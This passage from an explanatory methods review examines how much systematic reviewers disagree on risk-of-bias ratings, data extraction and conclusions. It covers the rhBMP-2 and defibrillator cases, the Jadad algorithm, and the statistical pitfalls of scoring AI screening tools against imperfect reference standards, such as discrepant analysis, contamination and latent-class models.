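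This result gives no sign that the revision solved the problem, but it doesn't prove that RoB 2 is less reliable than its predecessor. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues list overall kappas between 0.21 and 0.55 for individual reviewers using the first tool, but those were weighted kappas and came from different trials and raters.

Agreement improved after raters wrote down their own rules. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters assessed the 16 trials in a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. Their overall kappa was −0.15 on five trials they assessed before they had any shared rules. They then wrote instructions for answering each signalling question in this review. Afterwards, the kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other 11, and the average time per trial fell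 from 169 minutes to 41. The practice round and the instructions took about 40 hours in total. With so few trials and no comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the instructions and how much from practice.

### GRADE certainty ratings

None of these studies measured agreement on GRADE, but their results are relevant because risk of bias is one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a certainty rating. Hartling, Hamm and Milne (2012), in *Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments*, warn that variation among review groups may therefore produce arbitrary results.

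The nearest evidence comes from the physical therapy trials, where Armijo-Olivo and colleagues rated whole meta-analyses, much as GRADE rates a whole body of evidence. They gave each of the 17 meta-analyses an overall risk of bias, based on the rating that applied to at least 60% of its trials. Ten were "high" under the Cochrane ratings and "unclear" under the panel's. The kappa was −0.29, but with so few meta-analyses its confidence interval ran from −0.81 to 0.35. A GRADE reviewer might lower the certainty for both "high" and "unclear" or for neither, so some of these disagreements would disappear in the final rating.

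Reviewers can also disagree about the remaining four reasons. Suppose two reviewers have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of the five reasons, independently of the others. They would agree on all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Their final ratings would match more often, because lowering the certainty for imprecision has the same effect on the rating as lowering it for inconsistency. But in those cases the reader would still see different reasons for the same rating.

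### Poor wording or no right answer

Agreement may be low because the tools are badly worded, in which case better ones would help. Or some of the questions may have no single right answer, and then a better tool can only make reviewers choose the same answer.

Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Development of ROBUST-RCT* that RoB 2 is too complex, with up to seven signalling questions for one source of bias and phrases such as "deviations from the intended intervention that arose because of the trial context". Their alternative has six core items, each with two steps. Reviewers first rate what happened, such as whether participants were blinded, on a scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". They then judge the resulting risk of bias. Junior team members can do the first step and senior members the second. Each team sets its own percentage thresholds for missing data.

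Separating the steps is an improvement because it shows whether two reviewers disagree about the trial or about what its flaws imply. There is much less evidence on agreement. Wang, Keitz and colleagues tested drafts on 15 junior reviewers, each of whom assessed one trial. Four of the first five got an item on intention-to-treat analysis wrong, which means analysing everyone in the group to which the trial assigned them. The panel removed it from the core items, and later testers answered the core items correctly. The correct answers were those that two of the developers had agreed on, and the paper gives no figures for agreement between raters. Leaving out hard questions can raise agreement without helping reviewers answer them. The panel preferred items that non-experts could judge easily, and it made assessing the balance of other treatments between the groups optional because it considered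 the judgements too complex for many junior reviewers.

Reviewers who agree more with each other after training can still disagree with experts. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned four doctoral students to minimal training or about eight hours of intensive training, then had them rate 56 trials with the first Cochrane tool. On individual items, kappas ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 between the two intensively trained students and from 0 to 0.38 between the other two. Kappas between the intensively trained pair's joint answers and those of two experts who used the same instructions ranged from 0.41 to 0.90. The lowest was for blinding of outcome assessors, an item on which the intensively trained students agreed perfectly with each other. Each group had only two people, so the exact figures mean little.

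Comparisons between teams are more informative. If most disagreements were individual slips, discussion between two reviewers should reduce them. Hartling and colleagues tested this at four review centres, where pairs of reviewers reached joint ratings of 30 trials. Agreement between the centres' joint ratings was generally lower than agreement between individual reviewers on a larger set of trials. The two sets of kappas are not strictly comparable, since one is weighted and the other is Fleiss', but discussion within pairs clearly did not bring the centres into agreement.

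Teams also tend to be internally consistent. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent*, a study of how reviewers judge missing data, examined 729 reviews and found only 34 that gave different ratings to the same explanation. Each team seems to settle on a convention and keep to it, although some may have just copied their earlier answers. If confusing wording were the main problem, teams should contradict themselves more often.

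The two explanations probably apply to different items. How a trial produced its random sequence is a fact, even if the article omits it, and the trial's investigators may be able to supply it. Agreement on this item is usually among the highest. *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review*, in which all the trials came from one asthma review, reported a kappa of 0.86. Better reporting and clearer instructions should improve agreement on items like this. Whether 15% missing data is too much is a judgement. A tool could set a threshold of 10% or 20%, and reviewers could all apply it perfectly, but their agreement would not show which threshold is right.

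A third kind of case is whether knowing their treatment changed participants' pain ratings. The question has a true answer, since participants would or would not have rated their pain differently if blinded, but the article doesn't contain it. Evidence from many trials could help reviewers choose between conventions, if risk-of-bias ratings under one convention predicted exaggerated effects better than those under another. Hartling and colleagues compared effect sizes across risk-of-bias ratings in 154 trials and found no significant differences. However, only one trial had a low overall risk of bias, so their study had little chance of detecting a difference.

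### The agreement that reviewers expect

Review authors expect much higher agreement than these studies found. *Inter-reviewer reliability of human literature reviewing* (Hanegraaf, Wondimu and colleagues, 2024) collected the kappas reported in reviews of randomized trials and surveyed 37 review authors.

| Step | Average reported kappa | Number of kappas |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract screening | 0.82 | 12 |
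| Full-text screening | 0.77 | 14 |
| Whole screening process | 0.86 | 15 |
| Data extraction | 0.88 | 16 |

The surveyed authors expected kappas of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, whether people worked alone or with machine learning. On average, they expected higher agreement in the machine-assisted reviews.

Hanegraaf and colleagues suggest that the human figures could serve as a minimum for machine-assisted reviews. But few reviews report a kappa, and teams with a high one may be more likely to publish it. The figures also come from people working on the same review, who could agree on conventions beforehand. The figures don't cover risk of bias, for which four experienced raters using RoB 2 reached 0.16 on overall ratings. An AI system could fail to reach a minimum of 0.8 on those ratings while agreeing with each of the raters more often than they agreed with one another.

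## Reviews of the same question that reach different conclusions

Disagreements over single trials can lead two review teams to publish different answers to the same question. Discordant reviews are systematic reviews of the same or nearly the same question that report different results or conclusions. Researchers usually treat two questions as the same if they share a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome.

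### Different results and different readings

In the walking example, a team that uses Trial B's night-time pain gets a pooled estimate of −4.0, and a team that uses pain while walking gets −8.0. Two other teams might both get −6.0, with an interval from −9.2 to −2.8, but interpret the result differently. One recommends walking because the interval excludes zero. The other makes no recommendation because the benefit may be smaller than the 5 points that patients notice.

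SGEM (2021), an emergency medicine podcast, describes conflicting reviews of clot-dissolving drugs for stroke on TheNNT, a website that gives treatments colour-coded recommendations. The first review rated the drugs red, for no benefit. A second rated one of them, alteplase, green, meaning that its benefits exceed its harms. No relevant trial had appeared between the two reviews, and both groups had examined essentially the same data. A third group then chose yellow, for uncertain. Narrowing the question to one drug may explain part of the change from red to green, but it can't explain why the third group disagreed with the second.

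Bolland and Grey (2014), in *A Case Study of Discordant Overlapping Meta-Analyses*, cite a random sample of meta-analyses from 2010 in which 67% overlapped with at least one other, so reviews have many opportunities to conflict. How often they do is much harder to say, because the figure depends on what counts as a difference. In one set of 24 pairs of meta-analyses, the pooled estimates differed in 23 pairs, but the statistical interpretation differed in only six. Boston University's *Differences in meta analyses conclusions depend on methods* reports another comparison, of 40 pairs on heart disease, in which 37.5% had discrepant results.

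*Meta-analysis of clinical trials as a scientific discipline. II*, a study from the 1980s, sorted 46 papers into 20 groups, each on a single therapy. Ten groups contained different statistical conclusions and 14 contained different clinical ones, so the papers in at least four groups disagreed about what doctors should do without disagreeing statistically. These counts depend partly on the size of the groups, because a group of five reviews contains ten pairs and is more likely to include a disagreement than a group of two. Researchers also tend to study topics on which they already know the reviews conflict, which makes disagreement look more common than it is.

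### Separate reviews of one question

The 24 pairs mentioned above were about physical activity for preventing or treating chronic disease. The researchers matched each Cochrane meta-analysis with a non-Cochrane one on the same intervention, condition and outcome, published at about the same time. The non-Cochrane estimate was larger in 15 pairs and smaller in eight. On average it was 13% larger, and in four pairs it was more than twice as large.

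Much of the discrepancy arose because the teams included different trials. The 24 pairs covered 545 trials, and only about half appeared in both reviews of a pair. In 14 pairs, the teams interpreted eligibility criteria differently. Just one pair included the same trials, and its two estimates still differed because the teams extracted different data. Another pair reported the same estimate from different trials, so a matching estimate doesn't show that two reviews agree on the evidence.

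The researchers then looked at 22 trials for which the paired reviews gave different numbers, and found a reason for the difference in 15. For some of the others, they could not reconcile a review's numbers with the trial's article. This happened with both Cochrane and non-Cochrane reviews. Because the Cochrane reviews were of higher methodological quality overall, these pairs do not show how much two equally careful teams would differ.

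Reviews of implantable defibrillators, devices that shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, offer a more reassuring case. In *Exploring discrepancies in the findings of 20 systematic reviews*, Khamis, El Moheb and colleagues found 20 non-Cochrane reviews, all published in 2017, on whether these devices reduce deaths in patients whose heart muscle disease does not come from blocked arteries. All 20 teams searched after the last of the six relevant trials was published, but only seven included all six. Even so, the standard deviation of the pooled estimates was only 4%. For illustration, if the estimates centred on a relative risk of 0.80, about two-thirds of them would fall between 0.77 and 0.83.

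Some of that spread may come from teams reporting results on different scales rather than from disagreement. Half of the teams pooled relative risks, while others pooled hazard ratios or odds ratios. Suppose 20% of patients die with the device and 25% die without it. The relative risk is 20/25 = 0.80, but the odds ratio is (20/80)/(25/75) = 0.75. Two teams could report these figures from identical data without either making an error. Khamis and colleagues did find errors in data entry and reporting, as well as legitimate choices about the statistical model, the length of follow-up and whether to ask the trials' authors for more data. They consider it debatable whether the differences affect how anyone should interpret the findings.

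### Repeating a finished review

Comparing separate reviews shows how much they differ, but often not why. Another approach is to repeat a published review. In *Errors in the conduct of systematic reviews of pharmacological interventions*, Ford, Guyatt and colleagues (2010) did this for eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome, which together reported 16 pooled effects.

In five of the eight reviews, between 13% and 29% of the included trials did not meet the reviewers' own criteria. Six reviews missed eligible trials, 17 in total. All eight contained extraction errors, which affected 15 of the 16 pooled effects. After correction, five effects changed by at least 10%. Another four changed by less than that but gained or lost statistical significance, which can happen when a confidence interval ends very close to "no effect".

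Ford and colleagues treated their own answers as the accurate ones, but a repeat can also be wrong, and a difference over eligibility may be a matter of judgement. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) designed *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* to separate these possibilities. They repeated ten reviews of health interventions published in November 2020, each in two phases. In the blinded phase, the people doing the repeat knew the review's methods but not its results. In the unblinded phase, they compared their answers with the original, looked for the cause of every difference and corrected their own mistakes.

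Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years of experience, reran the database searches. For about half of the 43 searches that could be compared, the number of records found differed from the published number by more than 10%. The two specialists' record counts also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches, although both used the same printed search terms. They attributed the differences from the published numbers mainly to syntax errors, limits that the reviewers had not reported, and differences in database platforms' default settings.

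Two experienced reviewers then repeated the first meta-analysis in each review, starting with the full texts of all included and excluded articles. They screened 185 articles and disagreed with the original team on 13 (kappa 0.82). Four of these disagreements arose because the criteria in the published review were ambiguous or incomplete, and another four because the study's coordinator had passed on the criteria incorrectly or incompletely. Three were errors by the repeat reviewers, and the cause of the remaining two was unclear.

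For extraction, both teams had data from 40 trial reports, and Hamilton and colleagues traced 27 discrepancies:

| Cause | Discrepancies |
|---|---|
| Trivial differences between software packages | 9 |
| Values read off a graph | 7 |
| The review did not fully explain how to choose among a trial's results | 7 |
| Error by the original reviewers | 3 |
| Unknown | 1 |

Original reviewers' errors therefore account for only one discrepancy in nine. Three errors in 40 reports is a rate of 7.5%, close to the 9.8% of entries that were provably wrong in the reviews Xu and colleagues checked. The seven cases of unexplained choices reflect the same problem as Trial B's three pain scores. A more detailed protocol might have prevented these discrepancies, but better proofreading wouldn't have.

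### What counts as the same result

Hamilton and colleagues compared the pooled estimates using two definitions. They called a meta-analysis "fully replicable" if neither the estimate nor the width of its confidence interval changed by more than 10%. They called the repeat "meaningfully different" if the effect reversed direction or its statistical significance changed. The following table applies both definitions to the walking example, in which the original result was −6.0 (−9.2 to −2.8).

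| Change in the repeat | New result | Fully replicable? | Meaningfully different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial C left out | −5.6 (−9.1 to −2.1) | Yes | No |
| Pain at night used for Trial B | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.8) | No | No |
| Pain at night and random-effects | −6.3 (−13.4 to 0.7) | No | Yes |

In the blinded phase, eight of the ten meta-analyses were not fully replicable and one was meaningfully different. The meaningful difference arose because the replication's coordinator had not mentioned that the original team excluded a trial for its much longer follow-up. Anyone who had stopped after the blinded phase would have blamed the original review for the coordinator's omission. In the unblinded phase, five were not fully replicable and none was meaningfully different. But people who can see the published answer may be too ready to accept it.

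The finding that none of the meta-analyses differed meaningfully is uncertain because there were only ten, and the 95% confidence interval runs up to 28%. Hamilton and colleagues also tested two other analytic choices. In one meta-analysis, they removed results reconstructed from survival curves because the reconstruction may have been inaccurate, and the pooled estimate was no longer significant. In another, they added a trial whose average they had to estimate from its median and range, and the effect reversed direction. With these choices, two of the ten meta-analyses were meaningfully different.

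The definition of "meaningfully different" can also miss differences that matter to patients. In the walking example, −8.0 and −4.0 are both statistically significant benefits, so they don't count as meaningfully different. But patients would notice an average improvement of 8 points and might not notice one of 4. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude, but think a better one would probably not have changed their conclusions, because most of the changes they saw were small.

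### Why differences often shrink in the pooled estimate

Averaging explains much of the contrast between frequent discrepancies in the steps and small changes in the result. In a fixed-effect analysis, if one trial's result changes and its weight does not, then:

change in pooled estimate = trial's share of the weight × change in the trial's result

Trial B has two-thirds of the weight in the walking example, so changing its result from −4 to −1 moves the pooled estimate by 2 points, from −6.0 to −4.0. With ten equally weighted trials, the same change to one of them would move the estimate by only 0.3 points. Unrelated errors in several trials will also partly cancel out.

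Hamilton and colleagues applied their definitions to three earlier studies that had re-extracted data for published meta-analyses. The table also includes their own figures from the unblinded phase.

| Study | Not fully replicable | Meaningfully different |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
| Ford and colleagues | 31% | 25% |
| Carroll and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 42% | Under 10% |

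The largest study, by Xu and colleagues, covered hundreds of meta-analyses, so its figure for meaningful differences deserves the most weight. The 25% is four of 16 effects, all from reviews of one condition. On this evidence, repeating a review usually changes some numbers but seldom reverses the result.

That conclusion applies to repeats of an existing review. Hamilton and colleagues gave their reviewers the original team's articles and methods, and used that team's risk-of-bias ratings where needed. A team starting from scratch has to select the articles, choose the methods and rate the risk of bias itself. The exercise reviews are closer to that situation, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than two in four of 24 pairs. The differences also tended to run in one direction, and averaging over more trials doesn't remove a bias that affects most of those trials.

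Averaging also doesn't help much if a team has wide freedom to choose among each trial's results. When researchers calculated the smallest and largest effects that the available choices allowed in 18 meta-analyses, the median gap between the two was 0.40 standard deviations. Separate teams reviewing defibrillators still got very similar estimates, but they had only six trials to find, and their outcome, death from any cause, leaves little room for choice.

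### Two teams with the same patient data

The clearest comparison of two reviews concerns rhBMP-2, a protein that promotes bone growth. Surgeons use it instead of a graft from the patient's hip bone when fusing vertebrae. After a controversy over the protein's side effects, including a possible cancer risk, the manufacturer, Medtronic, gave its trial data to the Yale University Open Data Access Project, which commissioned separate reviews from the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University.

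Both teams received individual patients' records from 17 trials, with 2,091 participants in total. They had the same research aims, funding and time, and neither knew the other's methods or findings until both had published in 2013. In *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*, Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) examined where the two reviews differed.

The York and Oregon teams each analysed 11 of Medtronic's randomized trials. York also obtained patient records from a trial that Medtronic had not funded, and used them to assess benefits. Oregon found the same trial but did not ask for its records, so it could only describe the results in words.

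The teams differed more in how they combined the trials. York pooled all types of fusion surgery and found no evidence in a subgroup analysis that the effect varied between them. Oregon analysed benefits separately for each type and judged that only two had enough trials to pool: anterior fusion, in which the surgeon reaches the spine from the front, and posterolateral fusion, in which the surgeon reaches it from the back. For cancer, both teams pooled all types, but Oregon reported the risk at 24 and 48 months and York only up to 48 months.

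| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion (relative risk) | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | Anterior: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24); posterolateral: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Physical health score, 0 to 100 (difference in points) | 1.93 (0.63 to 3.22) | Anterior: 3.68 (0.86 to 6.49); posterolateral: 1.10 (−0.6 to 2.86) |
| Cancer at 24 months (relative risk) | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer at 48 months (relative risk) | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

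These figures come from Low and colleagues' table. York's journal article, *Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion* (2013), reports a 12% increase in fusion (2% to 23%), compared with 14% in the table.

York found a statistically significant improvement in fusion and Oregon did not, although Oregon's estimate for posterolateral surgery is higher than York's. Part of the reason is that Oregon split the trials into two analyses, which left fewer patients in each and widened the intervals. But combining Oregon's two estimates with the fixed-effect method used in the walking example gives a relative risk of about 1.10 (0.97 to 1.25), which is still not significant. The rest of the difference must come from York's extra trial, its inclusion of other types of surgery, or the teams' different statistical models.

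The cancer results differ mainly because of the choice of time point. At 48 months the two estimates are very close, and neither is significant. Only Oregon reported that the risk at 24 months was more than three times as high with rhBMP-2. It advised caution about this figure because the cancers were of different kinds and the absolute risk was low.

The teams' conclusions differed more than their estimates. York concluded that rhBMP-2 improves fusion but reduces pain by too little to matter clinically, and that the evidence of a cancer risk is "inconclusive". It wanted doctors to explain these findings so that patients could choose. Oregon found "no proven clinical advantage over bone graft" and struggled to identify any clear use for the product. A surgeon treating a patient at high risk of failed fusion could reasonably cite York's review to justify using rhBMP-2, or Oregon's to justify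 avoiding it.

Low and colleagues consider both approaches defensible, and could not agree among themselves on how to interpret the differences. Rechecking the patient records wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is over which analysis is most useful and how much a better fusion rate is worth if patients feel little improvement.

### Choosing among discordant reviews

A doctor who finds conflicting reviews still has to decide what to do. In 1997, Jadad, Cook and Browman published a procedure, now known as the Jadad algorithm, for choosing among them. Its criteria depend on what the reviews have in common.

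| What the reviews have in common | What the reader should do |
|---|---|
| Different questions | Choose the review closest to the problem at hand |
| Same question and trials, different quality | Choose the review of the highest quality |
| Same question, trials and quality | Compare how the teams extracted and combined data, and how they handled differences among the trials' patients and treatments |
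| Same question and eligibility criteria, different trials | Compare the searches and how each team applied the criteria |
| Same question, different criteria and trials | Compare publication status, the quality of the trials, language restrictions and any analysis of individual patients' data |

For the rhBMP-2 reviews, the reader would use the fourth row because York included an extra trial, and might prefer York's review because it obtained more data. But the teams disagreed mainly about how to combine the trials, which the algorithm covers only in the third row, for reviews that include identical trials.

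Researchers tested whether different users of the algorithm would make the same choice. They found 21 published papers that had used it to choose among conflicting reviews, 18 of them on bone and joint conditions. They hid each paper's choice, wrote detailed rules for applying every step, and chose a review themselves. They selected a different review from the paper's in 13 of the 21 cases (62%).

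One reason is that the original instructions leave a lot to interpretation. The group took "publication status" to mean whether a review included unpublished trials as well as published ones, but five of the papers used it to mean how recent the review was. Twelve papers did not follow the steps in order. People who use the algorithm to resolve disagreements between reviews can therefore disagree in the same way themselves.

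The procedure also has a weakness that clearer wording wouldn't fix. The competing reviews didn't contain the same trials in any of the 21 cases, so nobody reached the steps that compare the reviews' quality. The researchers allowed more than one choice per case, and even with their detailed rules they selected nine reviews that they rated at high risk of bias, along with 19 at low risk.

Even when the selections differed, the chosen reviews agreed on the direction of the effect in 10 of 13 cases. Including the cases where the selections matched, the total was 18 of 21. Agreement on direction is a weak test, since one review could report a trivial benefit and another a large one. Until a better procedure exists, the researchers advise choosing the review that is closest to the question, most recent, most complete and at the lowest risk of bias. These criteria can conflict, for example when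 the newest review is also the least carefully done, and readers will then have to decide which matters most.

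## What an automated review is marked against

When expert reviews conflict, a researcher testing an AI system against them has to choose which one to use as the reference standard. If that review contains errors, or conventions that another team would reject, the system's score will reflect those as well as the system's own mistakes.

### Four kinds of reference standard

| Reference standard | How researchers obtain it | Main distortion |
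|---|---|---|
| A published review | They copy the decisions and numbers from a finished review | It contains that team's errors, and the AI model may have seen it in training |
| A fresh consensus | Two or more people answer every item again and settle their differences | One team's conventions become the correct answers |
| Adjudication of disagreements only | A further reviewer decides the items on which the AI and a human reference differ | Errors that both made count as correct |
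| Blinded adjudication of every item | A further reviewer checks all the items without knowing who gave which answer | It is slow, and the adjudicator's own errors and conventions remain |

Published reviews are the easiest source of answers. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, examined 29 papers on screening with language models. The usual method is to compare the model's decisions with human ones, which can make a good system look bad when the human decisions are wrong. In five of the eight drug reviews that Ford and colleagues repeated, a screener that correctly rejected the ineligible trials could have scored at most 71% to 87% for sensitivity, depending on the review.

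A new consensus removes many individual mistakes, but two careful groups can each reach a different one. An AI system that exactly reproduced the overall risk-of-bias ratings from Armijo-Olivo and colleagues' panel would have agreed with the Cochrane authors' ratings only about as often as expected by chance.

In screening, many records never get a checked answer because nobody reads their full text. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared people and language models on 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze. The team selected 922 for full-text reading, obtained 859 and judged 316 eligible. Nobody knows how many of the 272 records not read in full were eligible, so they call their sensitivity figures "operational". For example, a screener that kept 262 of the 316 would have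 a measured sensitivity of 83%. If 10 of the records the team never selected were also eligible and the screener rejected them all, its true sensitivity would be 262/326, or 80%.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have struggled with these problems for decades. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for companies seeking US approval for a test, reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with the best available method of establishing the truth. A company that compares its test with anything less should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead. By that rule, many of the sensitivities that papers report for AI screeners should be called positive percent agreement.

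### The highest score a perfect system can get

Suppose every item has a yes-or-no answer. The system is wrong on a share *a* of the items and the reference on a share *r*, and their errors are unrelated. They give the same answer when both are right, which happens with probability (1 − a)(1 − r), and when both are wrong, which happens with probability ar:

observed agreement = (1 − a)(1 − r) + ar

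If the reference is wrong on 10% of items, a perfect system scores 90%, because it loses a mark for each of the reference's errors. A system with 5% errors scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. A 10% error rate in the reference is realistic, since Xu and colleagues found provable errors at close to that rate in published reviews. For extracted numbers, a perfect system also scores 90%, but two wrong numbers rarely match, so the term ar almost disappears and the system with 5% errors scores about 85.5%.

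If researchers know the reference's error rate, they can work backwards to the system's:

a = (1 − r − observed agreement) / (1 − 2r)

An observed agreement of 86% gives (0.90 − 0.86) / 0.80 = 5%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, describes seven correction methods for when the reference's sensitivity and specificity are known. Applying them to screening requires counts of each kind of right and wrong decision, which only seven of Madeyski and colleagues' 29 papers reported in full.

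An observed agreement of 94% would give an error rate of −5%, which is impossible. A small excess over the ceiling could be due to chance or to a reference that is better than the researchers thought. Otherwise the errors must be related, either because the system and the human reviewers made the same mistakes or because the system had access to the answers. In a 2003 draft of its guidance, the FDA warned that it is often unsafe to assume errors are unrelated, since a new test is often designed to measure the same substance as the old one. Similarly, an AI system and a human reviewer read the same article, and an ambiguous sentence can mislead both.

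Shared errors can change the score a great deal. If both are wrong on a share *b* of the items, then:

observed agreement = 1 − a − r + 2b

If the system is wrong on 5% of items and the reference on 10%, they agree on 85% of items when they never err on the same item and on 95% when the reference shares all of the system's errors, even though the system is equally accurate in both cases.

### Checking only the disagreements

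Asking an expert to settle only the items on which the system and the reference differ biases the score, although it takes much less time than checking everything.

Suppose there are 1,000 items. The AI is wrong on 50 and the reference on 100, including 20 on which both make the same error. They disagree on 30 + 80 = 110 items. An adjudicator who decides all 110 correctly will expose 30 of the AI's errors, but the 20 shared errors stay in the reference and are counted as correct. The AI therefore scores 97%, although its true accuracy is 95%.

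If a separate human team also makes 50 errors but is right on those 20 items, it loses marks for its 50 errors and for the 20 correct answers, so it scores 93%. In the next table, we assume that the human team and the original reference are never wrong on the same item.

| Reference standard | AI | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 89% | 85% |
| After adjudicating the AI's disagreements with it | 97% | 93% |
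| After adjudicating every item on which any of the three differ | 95% | 95% |

The AI and the human team are equally accurate, but the AI scores four points higher unless the adjudicator also checks the human team's disagreements. Even then, an error made by all three would go unnoticed.

In diagnostic testing, this practice is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The FDA calls it "a more complicated wrong solution" and gives an example with 220 patients. A new test agrees with an older one on 211 of them (95.9%). After a definitive test settles the nine disagreements, the apparent agreement rises to 219 (99.5%). But the new test was right for only 212 patients (96.4%), because both tests were wrong on seven of the 211 patients where they agreed.

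Rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the result. In the example with 1,000 items, flipping a coin for each of the 110 disagreements would raise the AI's score from 89% to about 94.5%. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that this bias usually makes a test look better than it is.

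Studies still use this practice. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after further testing of 62 discrepant results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handled the problem better. A laboratory that did not know the original results retested the discordant samples, and the researchers reported its findings without changing the main score.

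Researchers can also check a random sample of the agreements, as the FDA suggests, and still avoid most of the work of checking every item. In the example, the AI and the reference agree on 890 items. An adjudicator who checks one in five of these, or 178, should find about 4 of the 20 shared errors. Each represents five agreements, so the AI's estimated total is 30 + 4 × 5 = 50 errors, which is correct. This takes 288 checks instead of 1,000. The estimate is less precise than a full check, because finding 4 errors in 178 items is compatible with an accuracy from about 92% to 96%.

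### Answers the model has already seen

Reviews often publish their list of included studies, and many also publish the extracted numbers and the risk-of-bias ratings with reasons. A language model's training text can include these reviews and articles that quote them. A system tested on such a review may therefore recall the published answer instead of working it out from the trials, a problem called contamination. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair's presentation of guidance for review teams and developers, lists contamination among the concerns about using language models to extract data and assess risk of bias.

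Contamination affects judgement items as well as facts. A system that has been exposed to the walking review could return −4 for Trial B because the reviewers chose it, even if nothing in the protocol or the article favours −4 over −7. It could also repeat the review's errors, which is one way to detect contamination. If the published review contains a typing slip and the system returns the same wrong number, it has probably been exposed to the review. A number that the reviewers took from the wrong row of a table is weaker evidence, because the system could have misread the table in the same way.

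The simplest precaution is to test on reviews published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Even then, an earlier version of the review or a preprint may have appeared before the cutoff, and a system that can search the web may find the published review during the test. Researchers therefore need to check for earlier versions and block access to the review itself. They also need new reviews for each new model, so recent test sets tend to be small. Figalová and colleagues instead built their test from their own review, for which they ran the searches in February 2026.

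Researchers can also leak answers to the model. If they revise their instructions until its output matches a set of reviews, its score on those reviews no longer predicts how it will do on others. Thomas and Hair advise using separate data for developing the instructions and for the final evaluation.

### Better answers, and what they assume

Blinded adjudication of every item avoids the bias of checking only disagreements. It relies on the adjudicator being more accurate than the people and systems under test, and on the layout or wording of an answer not revealing who or what produced it. The adjudicator should read the source before seeing the candidate answers, since choosing between two answers makes it easy to overlook that both are wrong. Thomas and Hair note that such reference data take a long time to obtain for extraction and risk of bias, and that someone often has to judge the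 type and severity of each error by hand.

On a judgement item, such as which of Trial B's pain scores to use, the adjudicator's ruling is just one more opinion. It would be fairer for the adjudicator to accept both −4 and −7 while still rejecting +4. For risk-of-bias ratings, researchers can instead check whether the system agrees with reviewers as often as reviewers agree with one another. This comparison doesn't require a correct answer.

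Another remedy is to collect several independent answers to each item and use the majority. If three reviewers each make errors on 10% of yes-or-no items, at least two will be wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of items. A perfect system would then score 97.2% against the majority answers, compared with 90% against a single reviewer's. As with pairs of screeners, this assumes the reviewers' errors are unrelated.

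Latent-class models go further and estimate everyone's error rate without any trusted answers. They treat the true answer to each item as unknown ("latent") and infer it from the pattern of agreement. The best-known version comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. A simplified case with three raters and yes-or-no items shows how this is possible. Give each rater a score q equal to 1 − 2 × their error rate, so that a perfect rater has 1 and a rater who guesses has 0. The formula for observed agreement can then be rewritten for any two raters:

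2 × agreement − 1 = q of one rater × q of the other

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Suppose the AI agrees with reviewer X on 86% of items and with reviewer Y on 77%, while X and Y agree on 74%. The three products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, so:

q of the AI = √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9

The AI's error rate is therefore 5%. The same method gives 10% for X and 20% for Y.

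Dawid and Skene's full model allows each rater to have different error rates for different answers. It starts from a provisional set of answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each rater is wrong. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

The standard latent-class model assumes that raters' errors are unrelated once we know the true answer. Suppose the AI and X make the same error on 20 items in 1,000, instead of the 5 expected by chance. Their agreement rises from 86% to 89%, and the model gives error rates of 3.2% for the AI, 8.4% for X and 21.2% for Y. The model therefore makes the two raters that share errors look more accurate than they are, and the third look less accurate. This is a particular risk if two of the raters are AI systems trained on similar text. The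 FDA cautions that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates, so it recommends reporting the results of several. On judgement items, a latent-class model may return the most common convention as the truth.

### Imperfect answers can still rank systems

Even a flawed reference standard may show which of two systems is better. If the reference's errors are unrelated to those of both systems, subtracting one score from the other gives:

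observed gap = (1 − 2r) × true gap

If the reference is wrong on 10% of items, a true five-point gap between two systems appears as four points. The better system still ranks first as long as the reference is right more than half the time.

Ellen Voorhees tested this idea on search engines, using data from TREC, a yearly evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. For each of 49 topics, three people judged whether documents were relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, report that the overlap between any two of them was 42% to 49%. Overlap is the number of documents that both people call relevant, divided by the number that at least one does. Voorhees concluded that 65% precision at 65% recall was a practical upper limit for any search system, because that was how well people agreed with each other.

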